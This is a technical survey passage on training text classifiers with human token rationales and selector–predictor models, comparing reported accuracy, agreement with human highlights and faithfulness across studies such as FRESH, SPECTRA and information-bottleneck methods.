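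Joshi and colleagues timed 178 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk as they annotated 200 sentences from film reviews, with three workers per sentence. Choosing the sentiment took 141 seconds on average, highlighting the evidence for a given sentiment took 110 seconds, and doing both took 263 seconds. Two minutes seems a long time for one sentence, so the figures may include pauses. At 110 seconds each, highlighting 1,000 sentences once would take about 31 hours, and highlighting every training pair in e-SNLI once would take almost 17,000 hours.

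Joshi and colleagues also marked words automatically using published lists of sentiment words, which is cheaper than paying people to mark them. They trained models on short film reviews and tested them on Movies, a dataset of long ones. Accuracy was 89.8% without marks, 95.5% with human marks and 95.8% with the word lists. The lists did less well on artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling negation, so they aren't a complete replacement for human marks. But a word list is worth trying before paying for sentiment highlights.

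Marking fewer texts is another way to save money, though the evidence for it is erratic. Accuracy on Movies was 92.4% with a random 5% of the training sentences marked, 86.2% with 15%, which is lower than with no marks, and 89.8% with 50%. The extra marks probably didn't lower accuracy this much, since these are averages of three training runs, and the accuracy of the model without marks had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs.

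The same caution applies to the study's finding that half an hour of highlighting helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling new sentences. Half an hour is enough to highlight 16 sentences. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the new labels did harm at first because they came from different annotators than the original labels. With more annotation time, labelling new sentences helped more than highlighting.

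### Gains in accuracy are real but unreliable

Joshi and colleagues found that training on human token labels did not make any of their models significantly more accurate on text like the training data. Most of the benefit appeared on unfamiliar text. Besides the gain on Movies, the labels raised the F1 score of models trained on e-SNLI from 46.2 to as much as 55.3 on sentence pairs from another collection.

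Ferreira and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with fifteen training runs per method. An attention loss raised the F1 score on Movies from 91.0 to 93.1, a smaller gain than the one measured with three runs. Much of the gain came from having fewer bad runs, which is useful but different from making a good model better.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) make the broadest comparison in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, using six datasets: e-SNLI, HateXplain, film reviews, sentences that do or don't make an argument, and two older grammar datasets. They converted the grammar datasets' existing annotations into token labels. For example, the task might be to say whether a sentence names a person, with the name as the rationale. Splitting some datasets into several versions gave 14 tasks. They trained four models of 110 to 160 million parameters (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo)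 on each task, both with and without a loss on the last layer's attention, using three random seeds.

The average F1 score improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about as many as chance would produce. The gains were consistent across seeds in roughly ten combinations: five for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that even this count is uncertain, because three runs are very few for estimating a confidence interval. The attention loss did not lengthen training, so nearly all the extra work the method requires is annotation.

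BERT's one large gain was on the argument task, where its F1 score rose by 14% on new topics, from 0.69 to about 0.79. On topics seen in training, it rose by only 1%, from 0.81, so most of the gap between familiar and new topics closed. A plausible reason is that argument classifiers tend to rely on the vocabulary of their training topics and the marks made BERT rely on it less. But the same marks lowered the other three models' scores on new topics by 3% to 7%, so a developer can't assume that a gain with one model will carry over to another.

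Kamp and colleagues also compared keeping every word that any HateXplain annotator highlighted with keeping only the words that all of them highlighted. Relative gains were mostly larger with the more inclusive highlights, up to 22% for ModernBERT against 14%, and they conclude that disputed words help. But the inclusive highlights look better mainly because their baseline happened to be lower. Only the highlights differed between the two comparisons, yet ModernBERT trained without them scored 0.50 in the inclusive comparison and 0.55 in the other. Training with highlights raised these scores to about 0.61 and 0.62.

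### Informative marks don't help more

Sufficiency does not seem to reliably predict which human marks will help in training. Rationales have good sufficiency when the model does nearly as well on the marked words alone, and Kamp and colleagues expected such rationales to help most. Across the six datasets, the correlation between sufficiency and the benefit of training had the expected sign for BERT (−0.49) but was far from significant (p = 0.33), and for the other models it was weak or absent. Sufficiency also did not predict how well a token classifier could learn to find the marked words.

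For individual texts, the relationship tended to be reversed. The models were more often right about texts where removing the unmarked words greatly lowered the probability of the correct class. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that sufficiency measures the effect of the surrounding words more than the strength of the rationale. But part of the pattern follows from the formula. With two classes, the probability can fall by more than 0.50 only if it was above 0.50 on the full text, which means the model's prediction on that text was right.

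Carton and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to use the difference between good and bad rationales. They worked with BERT on e-SNLI and two datasets of longer texts, MultiRC (questions about short passages) and FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia). On MultiRC, an ordinary BERT was right 68% of the time on full passages and 74% of the time when it saw only the sentences that people had marked, so the marks clearly contain useful information. But BERT was still wrong on about a quarter of the examples when it saw only the marked sentences, including some that it got right with the full passage. Even training only on the helpful marks made no significant difference on MultiRC, and it lowered accuracy on the other two datasets.

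Their accuracy figures, in percent, show how hard it is to turn good marks into a better model:

| Dataset | BERT without marks | Selector trained on marks | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Another experiment helps explain the basic selector's result on MultiRC. Carton and colleagues deleted random words from the human rationales and found that their advantage over the full text disappeared once about 40% were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. The basic selector found only 53% of the marked words, too few to be useful. The best variant found 78%, partly because its loss penalized missing a marked word more than including an unnecessary one. The gains were statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI.

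That best variant achieved its accuracy by giving up the part of the design that tied the explanation to the prediction. On all three datasets, it only tagged each word as important or unimportant and no longer hid the unselected words from the predictor. The predictor could therefore use any word, and Carton and colleagues concede that this gives only a weak guarantee that the highlighted words matter.

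### Matching the marks without using the words

An attention loss makes attention resemble the human marks, but this does not guarantee that the model relies on the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether it does, using attribution methods that were not used in the loss. Some of these, such as attention rollout, ALTI and DecompX, follow each word's influence through all the layers instead of just one. Their model was again small and trained on film reviews, with marks derived from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases.

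The table shows how well each method's scores agree with the human marks. An agreement of 100 means every marked word scores higher than every unmarked one, and 50 is chance.

| Attribution method | No marks | Loss on top-layer attention | Strict loss on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input×Gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
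| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

With the loss on top-layer attention, agreement with the human labels more than doubled for the scores that the loss acted on directly, rose a little for ALTI, and hardly changed for the rest. Training had altered the top layer but left the computation below it mostly the same, so someone who looked only at the attention weights would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to rely on the tokens people marked.

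The four attribution methods give only estimates, but the last column shows that they are sensitive enough to detect a shift toward the marked words when there is one. In that column, training was constrained to keep the loss on attention rollout close to the lowest value it could reach, and all four methods registered a large change.

The shift lowered F1 from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original test set and from 91.0 to 89.6 on Movies. A similarly strict loss on Input×Gradient lowered F1 on Movies to 75.8. So the models that did better on unfamiliar text were not the ones that relied more on the marked words, which undermines the usual explanation of why human marks help. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one model and one task, but a loss applied to one layer can be satisfied within that layer, and this mechanism isn't specific to film reviews.

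On hate speech, the attention loss of Eilertsen and colleagues likewise raised the overlap between the model's highlights and human marks, from 0.13 with plain BERT to 0.54. Comprehensiveness, the fall in probability when the highlighted words are removed, went from 0.447 to 0.417, so removing those words affected the prediction no more than before. Sufficiency, the fall when only the highlighted words are kept, improved from 0.057 to −0.013. The paper describes its explanations as more faithful, but only sufficiency supports this, and the change is small beside the fourfold rise in agreement with people.

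Training on class labels alone can also raise agreement with human highlights. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned larger language models this way in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. For Llama-2-7B on e-SNLI, agreement between Input×Gradient and the human highlights rose from 35 to 46 out of 100. But when they asked Llama-3-8B to name the important words itself, agreement fell from 43 to 30 after the same kind of training, even though the model had become better at the task.

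Fayyaz and colleagues' results also show that the highlights that best match human marks aren't necessarily the most faithful. On short biographies of medical professionals, the words that Llama-3-8B named agreed with the human marks better than its Input×Gradient scores did (60 against 46). Overall, though, attribution scores were more faithful than highlights that models produced on request. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, accordingly treats human-annotated datasets as tests of plausibility.

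### When labels are still worth buying

Token labels can make sense when a developer needs a model to be accurate on new kinds of text. The strongest evidence for them is BERT's gain on new argument topics. Because the gains vary so much between models, a prudent developer would label a few hundred texts first, train with at least five or ten seeds, and buy more labels only if the improvement on the new texts is larger than the spread between seeds.

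A known shortcut is another reason to collect human token labels, if the shortcut is hard to describe in a list. If a classifier relies on a few dozen words that it should ignore, a word list can mark them without annotators. Human labels are more useful when the right evidence depends on context, as in a passage where only one sentence answers the question. Even then, the developer should test for the shortcut directly. Hate speech detectors, for example, tend to give too much weight to the names of social groups. The attention loss of Eilertsen and colleagues barely improved BERT's ability to tell harmless posts that mention such groups from hateful posts that don't (0.709 to 0.718, where 1 is perfect). Among posts that all mention such groups, it made BERT worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones (0.762 to 0.714).

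Finally, some audiences need highlights that look sensible. A moderator with hundreds of posts to review may want to see the offensive words quickly, and for that purpose human marks are the right training target. People had also marked about 94% of the words that Eilertsen and colleagues' model highlighted. The interface should then present the highlights as passages worth reading, not as the reasons for the model's decision. If the developer only needs to know whether people would accept the highlights, it is enough to mark a test set and leave the training data unmarked.

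## Predicting from a few selected tokens: sparsity penalties

A classifier that can read only a few words of each text provides its own highlight. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built one from a selector and a predictor, the pair that Carton and colleagues later trained on human marks. The selector reads the whole text, but the words it drops never enter the predictor, so they can't affect its output directly. Training uses ordinary labels for whole texts, and a sparsity penalty on the selection takes the place of human marks. (Developers can also put a sparsity penalty on a model's attribution scores, but that model still reads everything.)

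### Charging for words and breaks

Besides a fixed charge for each kept word, Lei and colleagues charge for each *break*, a point where a kept word stands next to a dropped one, because they want phrases that people can read:

total loss = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of breaks)

Their texts were beer reviews, with star ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the review "The plot is thin, but the lead actor is superb" comes with four stars out of five, or 0.80. The predictor gives 0.75 when it sees "thin" and "superb", and 1.00 when it sees only "superb". With λ₁ at 0.01, the two selections compare as follows:

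| Words kept | Squared error | Number of words | Number of breaks | Loss with λ₂ = 0.005 | Loss with λ₂ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thin, superb | 0.0025 | 2 | 3 | 0.0375 | 0.0825 |
| superb | 0.0400 | 1 | 1 | 0.0550 | 0.0700 |

When the penalty per break is small, keeping both words gives the lower loss. When it is 0.02, keeping only "superb" gives the lower loss, even though the prediction gets worse. The complaint about the plot then disappears from both the highlight and the predictor's input. The highlight still accurately shows what the predictor read, but a penalty chosen for readability has changed what the model predicts.

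Lei and colleagues checked their selections on 994 reviews in which people had marked which sentences discuss which aspect of the beer. When the selector kept 14% of the text to predict the rating for appearance, 96% of the kept words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model that kept a similar share. For palate, the selector scored 80% and the attention model 65%. These numbers measure plausibility, and the test is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts.

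### Training through a yes-or-no choice

The selector either keeps a word or drops it, so a slight change in its weights usually leaves the selection, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Training then has no signal showing which changes would help. Trying every selection isn't feasible either. Ten words have 1,024 possible selections, and an average beer review of 145 words has about 4 × 10⁴³.

Lei and colleagues get round this by sampling. The selector gives each word a probability of being kept, and the program draws a few selections (or *masks*) from those probabilities and computes the loss for each. It then estimates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the selector's weights:

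gradient ≈ average over the sampled masks of (loss of the mask × gradient of the log probability of the mask)

Suppose the program draws the two masks in the table, with λ₂ at 0.005. Both losses are positive, so the update lowers the probability of both masks, but it lowers the probability of selecting "superb" alone more because that mask has the larger loss. Over many updates, probability moves toward selections with lower loss. The estimate is right on average, but it is very noisy because it uses only a handful of draws from so many possible masks.

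Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, rebuilt this design on top of BERT and found that the noise made its results vary widely. On single sentences from film reviews, one version's F1 score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five random seeds. They tried 20 combinations of λ₁ and λ₂, and in many runs the selector ended up keeping either the whole text or nothing. Changing the target length required a new search.

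Some later methods replace the yes or no with a number between 0 and 1 during training, so that gradients can be computed. They still involve random draws and can be just as delicate to train. Jain and colleagues tested one such method, by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues, and measured an F1 of about 0.60 on the film sentences. In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) tuned the same method more carefully, used its original rule for choosing words at test time, and got 0.80. The results of published comparisons between selector–predictor models probably depend a good deal on how carefully researchers tuned the baseline.

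**FRESH**, Jain and colleagues' method, avoids the problem by never training the selector and predictor together. An ordinary classifier is first trained on full texts, and its attention or gradients are used to score each word. A simple rule then keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage of a set length, and a second classifier is trained on the kept words only. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the kept words serve as an explanation of the second.

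The table gives F1 scores for the better variant of each method:

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training by sampling | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AG News (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movies (long film reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
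| MultiRC (questions on passages) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH's score barely drops on long reviews, where sentiment recurs throughout the text, but it drops nine points on single sentences. These average 17 words, so keeping a fifth of the text leaves only three or four. FRESH needs no search over penalty weights, so it is the obvious method to try first.

Jain and colleagues also showed the highlights to people and asked them to guess the label. People were right about 92% of film reviews with unbroken passages from FRESH, and about 84% with random passages of the same length. On MultiRC, they scored 69% with FRESH, 65% with random passages and 87% with the passages that annotators had marked. Evidently, a passage that is useful to the predictor may not be as useful to a reader.

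Guerreiro and Martins keep the joint training but remove the randomness. The selector gives each word a score, and a layer between the two networks finds the mask values, each between 0 and 1, that maximise

sum of (score × mask value) + bonuses for keeping neighbouring words − ½ × sum of (mask value)²

while keeping at most a set share of the text. The squared term makes the mask respond smoothly to the scores, so training can use exact gradients. For a single word, ignoring the bonuses and the budget, the best mask value is just its score, cut off at 0 and 1. A score of −2 gives 0, a score of 3 gives 1, and a score of 0.3 gives 0.3.

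The results vary little between runs. On hotel reviews, F1 ranged from 0.90 to 0.92 across five seeds, compared with 0.62 to 0.69 for one version of the sampling method. On beer reviews, agreement with human annotations ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, compared with 0.00 to 0.90 for the tuned method of Bastings and colleagues. On hotel reviews, however, that method had higher average agreement with human annotations (0.52 against 0.37).

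The drawback is that mask values can be fractional. A word with a value of 0.3 reaches the predictor at reduced strength, which an ordinary highlight doesn't show, so anyone who displays these rationales should show the values too.

### Setting the share of text in advance

A charge per word sets a price, and the developer finds out only after training how many words the selector buys at that price. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, let the developer set the share directly. An *information bottleneck* is a compressed version of an input that retains as little as possible about the input and as much as possible about the label. Here the compressed version is a selection of whole sentences, and the loss is

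total loss = −ln(probability of the correct label) + β × sum over sentences of [p ln(p/π) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − π))]

where p is the selector's probability of keeping a sentence and π is the target share. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from π. With π at 0.20, it is 0 when p is 0.20, 1.15 when p is 0.90, and 0.15 when p is 0.02. The selector therefore pays for keeping too little as well as for keeping too much.

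The bottleneck works better than a per-sentence penalty that stops once the selection is short enough. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the target was to keep 20% of the sentences. The selector kept 4% with the penalty and 22% with the bottleneck. On MultiRC, where the target was 25%, it kept 11% with the penalty and 26% with the bottleneck.

Oddly, the formula gives no penalty to a selector that keeps every sentence with probability 0.20, regardless of content. In a text of five sentences, a selector that keeps one sentence with probability 0.90 and each of the others with probability 0.02 gets a penalty of 1.76 × β. Useful selection always incurs a penalty, so β has to be small enough for better predictions to outweigh it.

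Paranjape and colleagues measured agreement with human marks by token F1, where 100 is a perfect match. Sentences selected with the bottleneck matched the human marks better than those selected with the per-sentence penalty on all six datasets, but agreement was still low, at 24.9 on MultiRC and 27.5 on Movies. The comparison model that read the full text without selecting sentences scored 29.1 and 35.1, presumably because the scoring counted the entire text as its selection. When trained without human marks, the method finds sentences that help the predictor, but people often chose different ones.

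They then added human marks for a quarter of the training texts, with a loss for matching the marks in place of the bottleneck term:

| Dataset | Agreement, no marks | Agreement, 25% marked | Task F1, no marks | Task F1, 25% marked | Task F1, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 42.7 | 63.9 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| MultiRC | 24.9 | 54.0 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Movies | 27.5 | 28.2 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 91.0 |
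| BoolQ | 12.8 | 19.2 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 6.9 | 10.8 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 52.1 |

Paranjape and colleagues conclude that a modest number of marks can close the gap to a full-text model. This holds for FEVER and MultiRC, where a few specific sentences determine the answer, but on Movies most of the gap remained, and on BoolQ the marks made the predictions slightly worse. Evidence Inference is a special case because the program that shortened the articles beforehand often removed the relevant passage. A developer whose task resembles FEVER could reasonably pay for some marks, and marking sentences should take less time than marking words.

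### Are these models faithful by construction?

Jain and colleagues call their rationales faithful by construction because the predictor sees only the kept words. This guarantee applies only to the step from those words to the label, not to the earlier step in which the selector reads the full text and chooses what to keep. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain why it selected those words or how the predictor uses them.

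*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes how this gap could make a highlight worthless. Suppose the selector in effect classifies the review itself, then keeps a word from the first half of the text if the review is positive and a word from the second half if it is negative. The predictor can then infer the label from the word's position without using its meaning. The selector could also encode the label in the number of words it keeps, or by keeping a comma for one class and a full stop for the other.

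To see whether real selections carry such signals, the paper trained a separate network to guess a model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. On IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, the network was right 69% of the time for the design of Lei and colleagues and 54% for FRESH. On AG News, where chance is 25%, the figures were 41% and 35%. Counts of punctuation marks, capitals and words in the selected text also predicted the decisions. For the design of Lei and colleagues on IMDB, predictions from these counts were right 58% of the time, against 51% for the same counts in the full text.

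None of this proves that the predictors use such signals, as the paper points out. Some of the correlation may come from how reviews are written. If reviewers tend to put complaints early and praise late, even a perfect selector would keep words in different places for the two classes. Still, FRESH scores lower on both datasets, as we would expect if part of the signal comes from joint training. Its selection step never learns from the predictor's errors, so training can't strengthen a signal between the two.

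The kept word can also be relevant without being the reason for the prediction. In the paper's invented example, a reviewer enjoys a film about the history of Iran and is disappointed only that it is short. A selector might have learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but if training rewards it for resembling human highlights, it could keep "disappointed" instead. The predictor then outputs "negative", and the highlight suggests that the model misread an ambiguous word. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the output, although the predictor receives neither word. The lack of human labels is an advantage here because it gives the selector less incentive to keep "disappointed" when "Iran" would serve the predictor equally well.

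A developer can check for this kind of hidden influence by changing only words that the selector dropped, running both networks again, and seeing whether the label changes. If it does, a word outside the highlight affected the answer through the selector. The check leaves the text whole, so it also avoids the problem that fragments cause for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* proposes reversing the order of the steps. The model first predicts from the full text. A selector then looks for a few words that lead the same model to the same answer, and a final step verifies that they do. The highlight can't have signalled the answer, because the answer came first, and accuracy doesn't suffer. But this order no longer guarantees that the dropped words had no effect on the prediction. The highlight shows some evidence that supports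 the answer, and the model may have relied on other evidence too. Because the model must also predict from fragments, its training uses random masking.

### Shortcuts in the data and shortcuts from the selector

A selector and a predictor can also jointly learn to rely on a meaningless clue, even if the dataset contains no misleading patterns. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. For example, a dataset might have 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all containing full stops, so that full stops carry no information about the label. If the selector happens to keep a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones early in training, 75% of the selections with a full stop are positive, and the predictor learns to treat full stops as a sign of praise. Keeping full stops in positive reviews then lowers the loss,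 so the selector does it more.

In an example that Liu and colleagues call cherry-picked, a trained selector kept only a full stop from a beer review, and the predictor correctly rated the beer's appearance as positive. For broader evidence, they made a selector keep a random 10% of each review and trained a predictor on these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little sentiment.

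However, the predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had mostly memorised the training reviews. The experiment therefore shows that a predictor will fit meaningless fragments, which is enough to start the feedback loop, but not that a selector can create a signal that works on unseen text.

Their remedy adds a third network, the attacker, which also selects words from each review but aims to make the predictor give the *wrong* label. If the predictor has learned that full stops mean praise, the attacker can succeed by selecting full stops in negative reviews. The training then alternates. The attacker improves its selections, and the predictor learns to give every class equal probability when it sees them, while still learning the task from the ordinary selections:

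predictor's loss = loss on the selector's words + loss for departing from equal probabilities on the attacker's words

Once full stops no longer affect the predictor's output, selecting them does not help the selector. Liu and colleagues report clear improvements over other recent selector–predictor methods on six text datasets. The method may struggle with mixed reviews, which contain real evidence for both sides. An attacker could select "thin" from the review with the superb actor, and the predictor would then learn to ignore a genuine complaint.

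An earlier method, FR, tries to prevent meaningless selections by making the selector and predictor share one encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. Liu and colleagues regard it as the strongest of the older methods for this purpose, but they note that such methods can still fail.

Other shortcuts do exist in the data. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a review that says a film "received a lukewarm response". The phrase tends to appear in reviews of bad films, but few people would accept it as a reason to dislike one. The method first trains a selector and predictor without human marks. It then applies them to a small set of marked texts and finds sequences of three or more consecutive words that the selector kept but people didn't mark. It treats these as shortcuts and, as in Liu and colleagues' method, trains the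 predictor to give every class equal probability when it sees them. On five *ERASER* datasets, Yue and colleagues report better predictions and better agreement with human marks than competing methods that use few or no marks.

This method still needs some token labels, and it counts every disagreement with the annotators as a mistake by the model. On the film reviews in *ERASER*, where the training marks cover only about half of the evidence, some of the supposed shortcuts must be real reasons. If the predictor relied on the lukewarm response and the highlight included it, the highlight was already faithful and useful to the developer. Removing the shortcut then improves the classifier without making the explanation more faithful. The full stop is different, because the selector kept it on the basis of other words that the highlight doesn't show.

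*UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in ordinary text classifiers without human marks. A language model reads batches of training texts, with the labels removed, and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. For each pattern, it writes a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. *UNMASK* then uses edited versions of the texts to check whether the classifier relies on the pattern. A developer could run similar code on a selector's output. If a full stop in the selection predicts the label but a full stop in the original text doesn't, the selector has created the correlation.

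Causal regularisers are another way to address shortcuts in the data. Liu and colleagues mention Inter_RAT, a 2023 method that uses *backdoor adjustment*, which generally means estimating how two things are related within groups that share a confounding feature, then averaging over the groups. For example, grouping film reviews by genre could keep a word typical of horror films from being mistaken for a sign of a bad film. The adjustment corrects for correlations in the raw data but not for those that a selector creates during training.

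### When no subset of the words is enough

All of these designs assume that a few words from the input are enough to determine the label. This is reasonable when the evidence is in one place, as in a beer review with a sentence about the smell, but doubtful when the answer depends on how the words relate to each other or on knowledge that isn't in the text. Paranjape and colleagues left e-SNLI and CoS-E out of their experiments partly for this reason.

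Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the assumption with explanations that people had written in free text. They trained one T5 model, a language model with 220 million parameters, to predict the answer from the explanation alone (plus the answer options, for CoS-E), and another to predict it from the explanation and the original input:

| Dataset | Accuracy with explanation only | Accuracy with explanation and input |
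|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CoS-E, three answer options | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| CoS-E, five answer options | 68.6% | 80.8% |

So even a human explanation, which can include facts missing from the input, often isn't enough without the question. The gap on e-SNLI is small, probably because its annotators had instructions to write explanations that stand on their own. Extracted words can't add such facts, so they would presumably do worse.

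Results got worse still when a model had to write the explanation before any answer existed. On CoS-E with three options, a predictor reading such explanations was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 62.0% when the explanations came from a model that produced an answer along with them. This makes sense because it is hard to know which reasons matter without some idea of the conclusion.

Guerreiro and Martins give more direct evidence about extraction. Their model for sentence pairs links words in one sentence to words in the other, instead of highlighting words. In the strict version, the predictor gets information about the first sentence only through these links. With at most four links per pair, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.82 on SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI. With at most six, F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.68 on MNLI, which has more varied texts.

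They also tested a model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shared vocabulary. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", though both use the same words. On pairs like this, where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, the model was right about 0.5% of the time. Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data raised its accuracy to more than 99.9%. Yet the links looked much the same in both models. An explanation that showed them would have barely changed even though the model reversed nearly all of its answers, because the added examples had changed how the predictor used the words.

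## Penalising the output distribution and the attribution scores

A model that reads only a few words of the input is less accurate when the label depends on more than those words. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) reports an F1 score of 73 for FRESH on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, against 91 for an ordinary classifier. Developers can instead let the model read the whole input and add terms to its loss that control its output when words are missing.

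The model still predicts from the full text. The rationale comes from a second output of the same network, a separate network, or an attribution method. During training, the model also runs on the rationale alone and on the text without the rationale. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, introduced earlier as tests, thus become training objectives. Words outside the rationale can still affect the answer, so the rationale is not guaranteed to be complete, and developers have to check whether the training worked.

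### The combined loss

A general version of the loss is

total loss = task error
+ λ₁ × divergence between the predictions on the full text and on the rationale alone
+ λ₂ × (maximum entropy − entropy of the prediction without the rationale)
+ λ₃ × sum of the absolute attribution scores

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the rationale alone gives the same probabilities as the full text. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, it peaks at ln 2 = 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when each has a probability of 0.50. The last term is an *L1 penalty*, which sums the absolute values of the scores.

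Suppose the rationale for "The plot is thin, but the lead actor is superb" is "superb". The model gives "positive" and "negative" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the full text, 0.8 and 0.2 on the rationale alone, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the other nine words. Then

divergence = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037

entropy without the rationale = −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.673

For the attribution scores, suppose that deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.30, deleting "actor" lowers it by 0.03, deleting "thin" raises it by 0.04, and deleting any other word changes nothing. With weights chosen for illustration, the loss is:

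| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task error, −ln 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.105 |
| Divergence | 0.037 | 1 | 0.037 |
| Entropy shortfall, 0.693 − 0.673 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Attribution scores | 0.370 | 0.1 | 0.037 |
| Total | | | 0.199 |

If the highlight were "actor" instead, and the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.55 from that word alone and 0.87 without it, the divergence would be 0.293 and the entropy shortfall 0.307. Their sum would be 0.600, compared with 0.057 for "superb", so training favours highlighting "superb".

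Training can also reduce the loss by changing the model's response to fragments while the highlight stays the same. The model could learn to answer 0.9 whenever it sees "actor" alone and 0.5 whenever "actor" is missing. Both terms would then drop to zero, making the highlight *actor* look ideal even if the model still relied on "superb" when reading the full review. A lower loss therefore doesn't show whether the highlight changed or the model's response to fragments did.

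### Keeping the highlight short

The two removal terms, like the tests they come from, do not discourage long highlights, so the loss also needs a limit on length.

Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021) ran into this problem in *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, while trying to train a model with few human marks. They train a BERT model, the *teacher*, on 100 texts per class with labels and token-level marks. The teacher then labels and highlights a large set of unlabelled texts, and a *student* learns to imitate it, giving more weight to the teacher's confident outputs. A sufficiency loss trains the student to predict the teacher's label from the teacher's highlight alone. A completeness loss maximises the entropy of the student's prediction when the highlighted words are masked. The student then becomes the new teacher, and the cycle repeats.

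On film reviews, adding only the sufficiency loss produced highlights that covered 93% of the words people had marked, up from 50% for the teacher, but only 22% of the highlighted words were marked ones. Bhat and colleagues describe this as selecting the entire input. That can't be true of e-SNLI, where the same loss produced highlights that covered only 12% of the marked words. Penalties for length and breaks, like those of Lei and colleagues, shortened the highlights but made the selection unstable in some cases, which the completeness loss helped to prevent.

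The full method reached an average task F1 of 66 across five ERASER datasets, compared with 61 for BERT trained on the same few labels and 77 for BERT trained on all of them. The unlabelled texts probably account for part of the 5-point gain. The highlights improved much less consistently. In a test on film reviews, their agreement with human highlights rose only from 32.5 to 33.5 out of 100, while task F1 rose from 67 to 75.

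These results provide little evidence about faithfulness, because Bhat and colleagues compared the highlights only with human marks. The sufficiency and completeness losses also probably have a limited effect, because they use the teacher's highlights. They mainly train the student's answers to masked texts, and influence the student's own highlights only through the part of the network that both outputs share. After about ten rounds the highlights drifted on most datasets, so Bhat and colleagues needed marked validation texts to decide when to stop training.

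### When the text repeats its evidence

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, highlight whole sentences and use a reward in place of the divergence and entropy terms. The program samples sentences according to the model's scores, runs the model on those sentences and on the remaining ones, and compares both predictions with the original:

reward = (matches from the selected sentences) − (matches from the remaining sentences) − |share selected − target share|

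The reward depends only on whether the predicted class stays the same. It is equally high whether the selected sentences keep that class's probability at 0.99 or lower it to 0.51.

The table shows the percentage of predictions that stayed the same, for models trained on human sentence marks with and without this reward. Higher is better when the input is only the highlight, and lower is better when it is only the rest of the text.

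| Dataset | Highlight alone, no reward | Highlight alone, with reward | Rest of text, no reward | Rest of text, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 85.1 | 97.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 |
| MultiRC | 81.7 | 82.3 | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Movies | 94.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 | 91.3 |

The reward clearly helped on FEVER. Both versions of the model correctly rejected the claim that the actress Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*, but only the version with the reward highlighted the sentence that names the role. The other highlighted a sentence with her date of birth and nationality.

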